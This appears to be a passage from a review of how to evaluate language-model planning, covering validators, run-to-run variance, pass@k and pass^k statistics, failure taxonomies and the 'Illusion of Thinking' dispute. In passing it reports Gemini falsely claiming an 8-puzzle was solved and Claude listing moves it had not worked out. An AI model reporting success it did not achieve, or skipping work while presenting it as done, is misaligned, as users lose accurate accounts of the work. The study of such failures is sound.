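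For the Game of 24, a baseline that needs few model calls is a revealing comparison. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, calculated that Tree of Thoughts can call the model 60 times for one puzzle. They instead asked DeepSeek-Coder to write two short functions, one that lists the possible next moves and one that recognises a solution. Getting the move function right took about two exchanges. An ordinary search program then used the functions to explore every possibility.

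An exhaustive search is practical because there are few possibilities. Four numbers allow 36 first moves, since there are six pairs and six ways to combine each, counting both orders of subtraction and division. Three numbers then leave 18 moves and two numbers leave 6, so the search covers at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states. It solved 1,361 of the 1,362 puzzles in the data set and found that the remaining one, as listed, had no solution. The whole set took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4. Tree of Thoughts had solved at most 75% of a harder subset of 100 puzzles.

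A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so evaluators can't apply the competition's rule of identical hardware. The best available substitute is to report elapsed time, tokens and price for the model, and time, memory and processor for the planner. Readers can then judge whether a small gain in coverage was worth the resources used.

### Where the model ends and its tools begin

In that experiment, DeepSeek-Coder wrote down the rules of the game with some help from a person, and a search program found the solutions. The result is useful, but it supports a claim about writing code rather than planning.

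Such combinations have become common. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from asking a model for a plan in one go, to pairing it with limited search, and then to having it write a solver for a whole family of problems. A high score means something different in each case.

| System | What finds the plan | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model | The model can produce valid plans |
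| Model with a validator that returns errors | The model, over several attempts | The model can produce or repair plans with that feedback |
| Model that writes PDDL for a planner | The planner | The model can translate tasks into PDDL |
| Model that writes a solver | The solver | The model can write a correct program for that domain |

Adding a planner can hide large differences in how well models plan on their own. On Mystery Blocksworld, La Malfa and colleagues report 33.3% for GPT-5.4 alone and 97.0% for Gemini-3-flash alone. When the models wrote PDDL and a planner searched for the plan, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Gemini-3-flash scored 97.3%. These figures come from the GPT-5-mini judge, so they are approximate, but the gap between the two models alone is far larger than the differences between gradings.

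A model that writes its own PDDL can also change the problem by accident. If it leaves out a precondition, for example, the planner may solve an easier task. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025) guards against this by keeping correct domain and problem files for each task, which VAL can use to check the final plan. It also reports separately how often the planner could read the model's files and how often the resulting plan was correct.

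Feedback from a validator needs the same care. VAL reports errors, and Howey and colleagues extended it to suggest repairs, originally for people planning space operations. If a researcher passes those suggestions to a model, VAL has done part of the repair.

### Do these rules ask too much?

Katz and colleagues raise and answer several objections. One is that language models often work on a different kind of problem, in which a user may describe a situation vaguely, change the goal halfway or leave out how the world responds to an action. Strict rules about valid plans could penalise a system that people find helpful. Katz and colleagues reply that such tasks fall outside standard planning until someone formalises them, and that researchers should find a well-defined version in which they can check correctness.

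Stating a task formally works well for testing claims that a model can plan, because it lets others check them. It is less useful for judging whether a model is a good assistant, because it removes the work of interpreting a vague request, which can be the hardest part of the job. A researcher can measure both planning and interpretation by giving the model the vague request in one test and the precise version in another.

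Another objection is that usefulness matters more than guarantees. If a model proposes plans and a validator rejects the bad ones, the user receives only valid plans. Katz and colleagues accept that this works when many of the model's proposals are valid. When few are, as in many long problems, the number of attempts needed can become extremely large.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. The position paper advises against directly comparing methods that can return wrong plans with methods that can't. But once a validator has checked every plan, a valid plan from a model is as good as one from a planner, so it is fair to compare their coverage under a stated budget.

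A validator can't guarantee, however, that the system will find a plan if one exists. A planner with that guarantee can also show that no plan exists, given enough time and memory. The models in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and in the rest they usually proposed a plan that broke a rule. A validator would have rejected those plans, but the user would not have learned that the task was impossible. Tests should therefore include some unsolvable instances.

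### Travel plans and other everyday tasks

A plan can be graded exactly even when its task is described in ordinary language. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described all their tasks in English, including one about assigning hospital patients to beds, and kept a hidden PDDL version for the validator. But the description has to match the hidden version. Katz and colleagues found that an earlier edition of the benchmark AutoPlanBench, which used a language model as translator, had turned "get-pop", an action for getting a soda, into "get population". Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had a model write their descriptions but checked them by hand.

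Travel plans are harder to grade, and Katz and colleagues, in their paper on Countdown, call travel planning loosely defined and difficult to formalise and verify. But a program can check much of a typical request. If someone wants three days in Rome and two in Florence for less than €900, with interesting museums and a relaxed pace, the program can use a fixed list of trains, hotels, prices and opening hours to check the dates, the connections, the total cost and whether each museum is open. The prompt has to state the conventions, such as whether a travel day counts for both cities, and the program should accept every itinerary that meets the conditions.

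No program can settle whether the museums are interesting or the pace relaxed. Howey and colleagues (2004) described a similar problem. People often have to do the planning themselves because some of their goals are political, ambiguous or even secret, and no planning language can express them. VAL can still check whether such a plan is executable, but people have to judge the other goals. For travel plans, researchers can likewise report coverage for the conditions that a program can check and have people rate the rest separately. If they combined the two in one score, a high rating for the choice of museums could offset an error such as including a train that doesn't exist.

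## How many runs are needed, and how should they be summarised?

A validator shows whether one plan works, but the same model may produce an invalid plan for the same prompt on the next run, so a single run per instance is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each with two control programs and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. A single run could have produced any of those scores, and researchers often report improvements of two or three points.

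Software repair takes a long series of steps that depend on each other, as planning does, though it is not classical planning. Planning studies often use fewer instances, which makes their scores vary more. With 100 similar tasks instead of 500, the scores would vary about twice as much.

### Why the same prompt gives different plans

At any temperature above 0, a model picks its tokens partly at random, and some reasoning models can't be set to 0. *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark, used temperature 1 for OpenAI's o3 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, because neither model accepted any other value.

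Temperature 0 removes the random choice but not all the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. In an analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Thinking Machines Lab identifies changing server load as the main reason that hosted models vary at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the same work, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 repeats of one prompt.

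A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which "know" beat "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% probability in one answer and lost by 46.64% to 46.65% in another. They tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across those combinations. The contest has only 30 problems, though, and on a set of 500 the model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

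One different word can change the outcome of a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens. One reply then proposed to "search for" a piece of code, while the other proposed to "check" the source. The first run made a change in the wrong place, and the second solved the task.

Server software can now prevent this variation, though LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. This makes a result reproducible, but a hundred identical answers contain no more information than one. Hosted models pose a further problem because the developer can update the model or the software around it without changing the name.

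### Variation between runs and between instances

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 Blocksworld instances. On a second run it might solve 66 of the same 100, because its answers vary. On 100 new instances it might solve 62, because they happen to be harder. Averaging more runs on the same instances reduces only the variation that comes from the model's answers, not the variation that comes from the choice of instances.

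Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard statistics to this problem. If a researcher runs each of n instances K times, the variance of the average score is

(V_instances + V_runs / K) / n

V_instances measures how much the success rate varies across instances. V_runs measures how much the outcomes of individual runs vary around their instance's success rate. A larger K shrinks only the V_runs term, while a larger n shrinks both terms.

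In Miller's example, the success rates of the instances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_instances is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. The table uses these values to show the standard error, in percentage points, for a researcher who starts with 100 runs and can add either repeats or new instances.

| Total runs | 100 instances, repeated | New instances, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
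| 200 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

However many times the researcher repeats the same 100 instances, the standard error never falls below 2.9 points.

That limit applies only if the claim extends beyond those 100 instances. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which covers a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which covers all questions of that kind. Enough repeated runs can estimate benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but a claim that a model solves Blocksworld is about generalized accuracy.

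Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove variation between runs. In a simple true-or-false version of the example, a success rate of 0.6 would become 1 and a rate of 0.4 would become 0. V_runs disappears, but V_instances triples to 1/4, so the total for a single run stays the same and repeats can no longer reduce it. The change can also alter the ability under test. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same control program.

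### At least one success, or success every time

Pass@k and pass^k show whether a model solves the same instances each time, which an average success rate doesn't. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers have long used pass@k to test code generation, because a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time.

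For one instance with success rate p and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

A model that succeeds in 90% of runs is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but its chance of succeeding in all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

These formulas apply to one instance at a time, and using them on an average over many instances can give a badly wrong answer. In the shop domain of τ-bench, GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all of eight attempts. The second figure is far higher than 0.61⁸, or about 2%, because some tasks were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible. Two models that both average 50% can differ even more. A model that always solves the same half of the instances and never solves the rest is dependable on that half, and its pass^8 is 50%. A model with an even chance on every instance isn't dependable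 on any of them, and its pass^8 is 0.4%.

To estimate both measures from n runs of an instance with c successes, researchers count the possible groups of k runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in ten runs and k = 3, pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%, and pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. The researcher then averages each measure over instances. Putting the observed rate of 0.6 into the simpler formula for pass@k would give 94%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

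Recent measurements show wide gaps between the two. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use software tools, and *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests them on operations research problems such as scheduling.

| Test | System | Runs (k) | Pass@k | Average run | Pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral-2 | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
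| E-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 87.6% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| ORAgentBench, hardest tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 32.4% | 13.7% | 2.9% |

In the last row, the agent solved 11 of the 34 tasks at least once, but only one task all three times. A paper that reported only the first figure would give a very different impression from one that reported only the second.

Researchers may also want to measure consistency separately from success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time on each. The measure needs a fair number of runs, since an agent with a true success rate of one half would score 0.2 on average after five runs, rather than 0. An agent that always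 fails gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Using this and other measures on 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly.

### How much can a checker add?

When a validator can pick out a valid plan, repeated runs quickly turn a low success rate into a high one. If a model solves an instance in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one valid plan grows with the number of runs as follows.

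| Tries | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a valid plan | 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |

A report that a system "solved the problem" could refer to any column in the table, so it has to include the number of tries. The figures in the table are based on a 5% chance of success per try on every instance. If the model instead always solves the same 5% of instances and never solves the others, a hundred tries will solve no more instances than one.

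Choosing the best of several runs is legitimate if the choice is made on different tasks from the final test. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), a model receives the same request n times at temperature 1 and writes n programs that estimate the distance to the goal. The researchers compare the programs on training tasks, then use one in a planner. If they had chosen the program with the best score on the test tasks, some of that score would have been luck.

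### What zero successes can rule out

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For a success rate p from n independent runs, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The normal-approximation (Wald) 95% confidence interval for 70 successes in 100 runs is 61% to 79%. With no successes, the interval has zero width, as if the model could never succeed.

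An exact calculation avoids this. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher, at 11.6%. A model that solves one instance in 12 would still fail 30 times in a row about 7% of the time. The same calculation works for perfect scores. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), three of four methods solved all ten household problems, but ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

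These limits are valid only if the runs are independent, but repeated runs at temperature 0 produce almost all the same tokens. If CogEval's 30 responses at temperature 0 were all copies of one answer, they would count as a single observation, and the upper limit would be 95% instead of 9.5%. Researchers can get more informative repeats by using the model's normal temperature or by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the prompt lists the blocks.

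Instances from the same domain are not independent either, because a model that gets one rule wrong will fail many of them. Miller treats related questions as clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading test. If N instances come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent instances. With 50 instances from each of ten domains and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 instances are worth about 32 independent ones.

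Programs that a model writes are another kind of cluster. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) had models write planning programs five times per task and reports how much the success rates varied. For one model on mazes, the standard deviation was 0.55, the largest possible for five rates between 0 and 1. Two or three of its programs must have solved nearly every maze and the others almost none. Testing one of those programs on a thousand mazes would have given a very precise success rate for that program but almost no information about how well the model writes such programs.

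### Comparing two models

Suppose one model solves 70% of instances and another 75%. If each gets its own independent set of instances, with one run per instance, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Larger differences need far fewer instances. About 90 per model are enough to tell 50% from 70%.

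Comparing both models on the same instances, one by one, is more efficient. In this invented example, both models try the same 500 instances.

| | Second model succeeds | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model succeeds** | 330 | 20 |
| **First model fails** | 45 | 105 |

The scores are again 70% and 75%. An unpaired analysis would put the difference between −0.5 and 10.5 points, a range that includes zero. A paired analysis puts it between 1.9 and 8.1 points, because the 435 instances on which the models agree provide no evidence about which is better. With this much agreement, about 400 shared instances would give 80% power. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), which concerns robots that must choose both actions and movements, used a paired test on 50 trials per experiment. It also corrected for the number of comparisons and counted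 time-outs as failures.

Repeating tasks makes a paired comparison more precise but doesn't add pairs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 after a single run of five tasks. A lead of 0.3 on one task added 0.06 to that average, so the other four together slightly favoured the trailing configuration. The author ran each task three times, averaged the repeats and analysed the results as five pairs rather than fifteen.

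### Dividing a fixed budget

For planning domains with a generator, new instances cost almost nothing, and the main expense is running the model. The best way to get a precise average score on a fixed budget is therefore to run the model once on each of as many instances as possible. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives similar advice for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Because questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, it recommends adding questions first and then varying the prompt.

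Long tasks probably leave more to chance than multiple-choice questions do. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared 432 agent configurations, with five runs each, and found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that variation between runs usually exceeds variation between questions once the comparison is paired, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference was 11 points without pairing or repeated runs, about 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both.

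Repeated runs are therefore most useful when researchers cannot easily add tasks to a benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 tasks typically takes nine runs of the whole set per agent (4,500 attempts), and a one-point improvement takes 36 (18,000 attempts). Few university groups could afford this, and the result would still apply only to those 500 tasks.

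Repeating only some of the tasks takes far fewer runs than repeating them all. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, describe running all 880 tasks of a coding benchmark once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the repeated runs rarely disagree, the single runs of the other tasks are probably trustworthy too. With the same total of 1,100 runs, this design usually gave narrower intervals than choosing runs at random, by a median of 31%. The intervals apply only to the benchmark's own tasks, not to new ones. A planning researcher with 1,200 runs could adapt the idea by running 800 new instances once and a random 100 of them four more times. This would give a good estimate of coverage from the 800 instances and a rough estimate of pass^5 from the 100.

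Some researchers save money by repeating runs only on the cheapest model. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* ran one set of experiments three times with DeepSeek-Flash and found that the differences between methods were much larger than the variation between runs. It ran Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B only once because of the cost. The repeated runs reasonably support the DeepSeek results, but the other two models may vary more between runs.

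### What to record

A score is hard to interpret or repeat without the settings used to produce it. Researchers should report the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature, any reasoning-effort setting and the token limit. *LexiCon* lists its token limits, which range from 8,000 for some models to 128,000 for GPT-5. A model that reaches its limit before finishing a plan fails for a reason other than planning. For models run on their own machines, researchers should also report the hardware, batch size and numerical precision.

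Researchers can guard against silent model updates by alternating between the models or prompts they are comparing instead of finishing one before starting the next. They can also repeat a small set of instances at the end to see whether the scores have shifted. Publishing the outcome of every run on every instance lets others make paired comparisons with a new model later without rerunning the old one.

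## What do the failures show, and how should they be reported?

A record of every run also lets researchers work out why a model failed. Suppose a model makes 100 runs, with these results:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | 40 |
| Complete plan that breaks a rule | 22 |
| Permitted actions that don't reach the goal | 8 |
| Answer cut off at the token limit | 12 |
| Refusal or request for clarification | 9 |
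| Answer in an unreadable format | 6 |
| Timeout | 3 |

The model succeeded in 40 of 100 runs, so the failure rate is 60%. If the researcher drops the 30 runs that didn't produce a complete, readable plan, the rate falls to 43%, which is misleading if those runs tended to involve the hardest instances. The researcher should therefore include all 100 runs in the failure rate and list each kind of failure separately.

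Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) report 25 samples per model at each puzzle size in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They kept only samples in the requested format but don't say how many they removed. With exactly 25 samples, every accuracy would be a multiple of 4%, but the paper includes accuracies of 18.2% and 44.1%. These fit 4 successes in 22 samples and 15 in 34, so the number of samples seems to have varied.

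The rule for ending a run also affects the failure rate. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), 23% of planning turns with the open model gpt-oss-20b ended in an invalid plan, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini. The test allowed only one repair, and the paper attributes some of the failures to this rule.

### Sorting the failures

Six categories cover most of what can go wrong in the plan itself.

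| Kind of failure | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action | An action's preconditions don't hold in the actual state |
| Wrong tracking of the state | The state the model describes differs from the actual one |
| Loop | The plan returns to a state it has already visited |
| Goal not reached | Every action is permitted, but the final state is not a goal state |
| Needlessly long plan | The plan is valid but costs more than the best known plan |
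| False claim about solvability | The model calls a solvable problem impossible or offers a plan for an impossible one |

A plan that reaches the goal doesn't add to the failure rate, even if it is needlessly long or contains a loop. One plan can also have several faults, as *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) allows in its six categories, so the fault counts may add up to more than the number of failed plans. Recording only the first error in each plan avoids this.

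A validator detects forbidden actions but not their causes. An example comes from the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the space, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, print a 16-move plan by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote down the board after each move. It went wrong here:

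| Move | Board the model wrote down | Actual board |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Slide tile 5 | 2 1 3 / 6 4 7 / □ 5 8 | The same |
| 8. Slide tile 6 | □ 1 3 / 2 4 7 / 6 5 8 | 2 1 3 / □ 4 7 / 6 5 8 |
| 9. Slide tile 1 | 1 □ 3 / 2 4 7 / 6 5 8 | Not permitted: tile 1 is not next to the space |
| 10. Slide tile 2 | 1 2 3 / □ 4 7 / 6 5 8 | Not checked, because the run has ended |

The validator reported a forbidden action at move 9, but the first mistake came one move earlier. When Gemini wrote down the board after move 8, it moved tile 2 as well as tile 6, which put the space next to tile 1. Move 9 was permitted on that incorrect board, but move 10 would have required tile 2 to move diagonally, and moves 14 and 15 were also impossible on the boards Gemini wrote down. Gemini ended its answer by stating that the puzzle was solved. This one plan contains a tracking error, at least four forbidden actions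 and a false claim of success.

Gemini then tried again from the last valid board. It tracked the board correctly for two moves, then made the same diagonal move. The validator reported an invalid move both times, although only the first came from losing track of the board.

Researchers can separate errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the state only if the model writes down the states. *LEAD* (2026) therefore requires models to give the resulting state after every move. Without such a record, researchers can only guess at the cause of a failure. For example, *SIMMER* (2026) found that models often tried to grab an egg while already holding a bowl, and attributed this to a poor understanding of physical limits. But the models could also have failed to keep track of the bowl, which would be an error in updating the state.

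### The 8-puzzle study

Schepanowski and Ling gave four models the same 50 puzzles, ten at each of five difficulty levels. They used a zero-shot prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt with three worked examples, and an "Algorithm-of-Thought" prompt that showed the same three examples solved by search. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle with each prompt, with no tools and a limit of 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes.

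GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the zero-shot prompt, 22% with chain of thought and 30% with the search exemplars. GPT-5-mini also solved about 8% with the zero-shot prompt, but fewer with exemplars. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle and Llama 3.1 8B none, mostly because of invalid moves. With exemplars, GPT-5-mini refused or asked for clarification much more often, and many of Llama's chain-of-thought answers contained no list of moves to grade. The exemplars changed how these models failed, which success rates alone would not show.

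After each failure, the models got up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid board. One version of the follow-up prompt presented that board as a new puzzle, another also named the error, and a third added the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% with the search exemplars and the fullest feedback. Its solutions averaged 48.9 moves, when 21.0 would have been enough, and took 24 minutes each. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached 18% at best, and both could do so by retrying from the last valid board without any feedback.

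The study also ended a run as soon as the plan returned to an earlier board, so a plan that looped and then reached the goal would have counted as a failure. The zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts allow any valid solution and don't forbid revisiting a board. The true success rates may be somewhat higher by the usual definition of a valid plan.

In the last experiment, a program gave the model the current board, a list of valid moves and the model's own previous move, and the model had to answer with only a tile number. The program made the move and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini ran out of moves in 68% of runs.

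Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they no longer have to work out which moves are valid. But each request in this set-up was separate, so a model could not see the plan it had been following or any earlier board. The prompt told it not to undo its last move, but the loop rule applied to every board it had visited. The current board contains everything needed to plan afresh, but the model would have had to find a good plan, up to 31 moves long, at every step.

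Comparing 30% with zero is also unfair, because the prompt with the valid moves was based on the zero-shot prompt. GPT-5-Thinking had solved only about four of the 50 puzzles with the zero-shot prompt, and a drop from four to none could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that these models played badly one move at a time without memory, but much weaker evidence of how well they could plan if allowed to write out a whole solution.

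### Executable plans that miss the goal

Models that all have a success rate of zero can still differ greatly. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, therefore measured executability as well as validity. An executable plan contains no forbidden action, but it may not reach the goal.

The three-block example from the first section shows that executability and progress towards the goal can diverge. Blocks A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C.

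| Plan | Executable? | Goal conditions met when it ends or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, put down B | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B | No | 1 of 2 |

The first plan breaks no rules but achieves nothing. The second puts A on B before it fails, although someone would have to undo that step to finish the tower.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained one small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains. The plans for these problems had 3 to 16 actions. They tested the model on problems with longer plans, of 17 to 32 actions, and on two new domains. The table gives the percentages of valid and executable plans after different kinds of training.

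| Training | Longer problems: valid | Longer problems: executable | New domains: valid | New domains: executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and plans only | 34.8 | 42.3 | 0 | 20.1 |
| Descriptions in shuffled order | 35.0 | 48.3 | 0 | 75.5 |
| Shuffled, and the model states each action's conditions and effects | 29.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shuffled, and the model repeats the goal and counts the remaining steps | 12.1 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 53.4 |
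| Reinforcement learning after the basic training | 41.5 | 51.3 | 12.5 | 23.0 |

In new domains, about 80% of the plans contained a forbidden action after basic training, but none did after the model had learned to state conditions and effects. All of that model's failures were plans that followed the rules but missed the goal. Scoring only validity would miss this difference, since the first three kinds of training look equally useless in new domains by that measure. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn call the change progress, and it is reasonable evidence that the model had become better at following unfamiliar rules.

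Executability is weak evidence of better planning, because a model can avoid forbidden actions by taking harmless ones. The study excluded plans with three or fewer actions to filter out trivial ones, but a longer plan that achieves nothing would still count as executable. Reinforcement learning produced the most valid plans in the new domains but almost the fewest executable ones. The study also concludes that repeating the goal brought no improvement outside the training range, although its table shows valid plans rising from 0% to 5.5% in the new domains.

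Comparing the rates of executable and valid plans can also test explanations of failure. The study attributes many failures on longer problems in Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children, to plans that left some children out. A plan with only that fault would be executable but not valid. In Childsnack, 67% of plans were executable and 66% were valid, so at most about 1% had only that fault, and nearly all of the failed plans must have included a forbidden action.

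### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models collapse when puzzles become large enough. They used four puzzles, whose size they could vary:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
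- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, their non-reasoning counterparts, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. In River Crossing, most models failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair version takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, even though most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

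They also put an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles and, when the models did no better, inferred that the models could not even carry out prescribed steps. That inference is fair for Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm gives the exact moves. But the Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

### Output limits and skipped work

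The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also dismissed it as a joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The reply's two main objections are still easy to check.

One objection is that long answers don't fit within the output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list of moves alone would have these lengths:

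| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with about 23,000 left for reasoning |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Failures at 13 or more disks are therefore no evidence about planning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from their revised paper. But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the first error typically came around move 40 or 50.

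The models may also have failed because they didn't work through the puzzles. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. This would explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. It also weakens the main reply from Shojaee and colleagues, that errors occurred long before the output limit, because a model that doesn't work out the moves will make early errors too.

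Small errors could also accumulate. If Claude had made an error in 2% of moves, its first error would have come at about move 50 on average. At that rate, it would have solved only about 53% of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but it solved nearly all of them. A fixed error rate therefore doesn't fit, and errors must have become more frequent in the larger puzzles. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse with ten disks whose labels were in random order, and fitted it with a model in which small random errors accumulate. A good fit makes this explanation plausible but doesn't rule out others.

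Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 and still saw the collapse, at eight disks instead of nine. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make slips at temperature 0.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request where the last had ended. It still failed at around eight disks, so answer length was not the main problem for this model. Accumulating errors could still explain the failure, because one wrong move in any batch spoiled the whole attempt. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly followed the rules but moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal, much as some of GPT-4's plans had looped in CogEval.

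### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen's other objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with six or more pairs. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across when k is 2 or 3, so a boat for three can take at most five. A boat for four or more can take any number.

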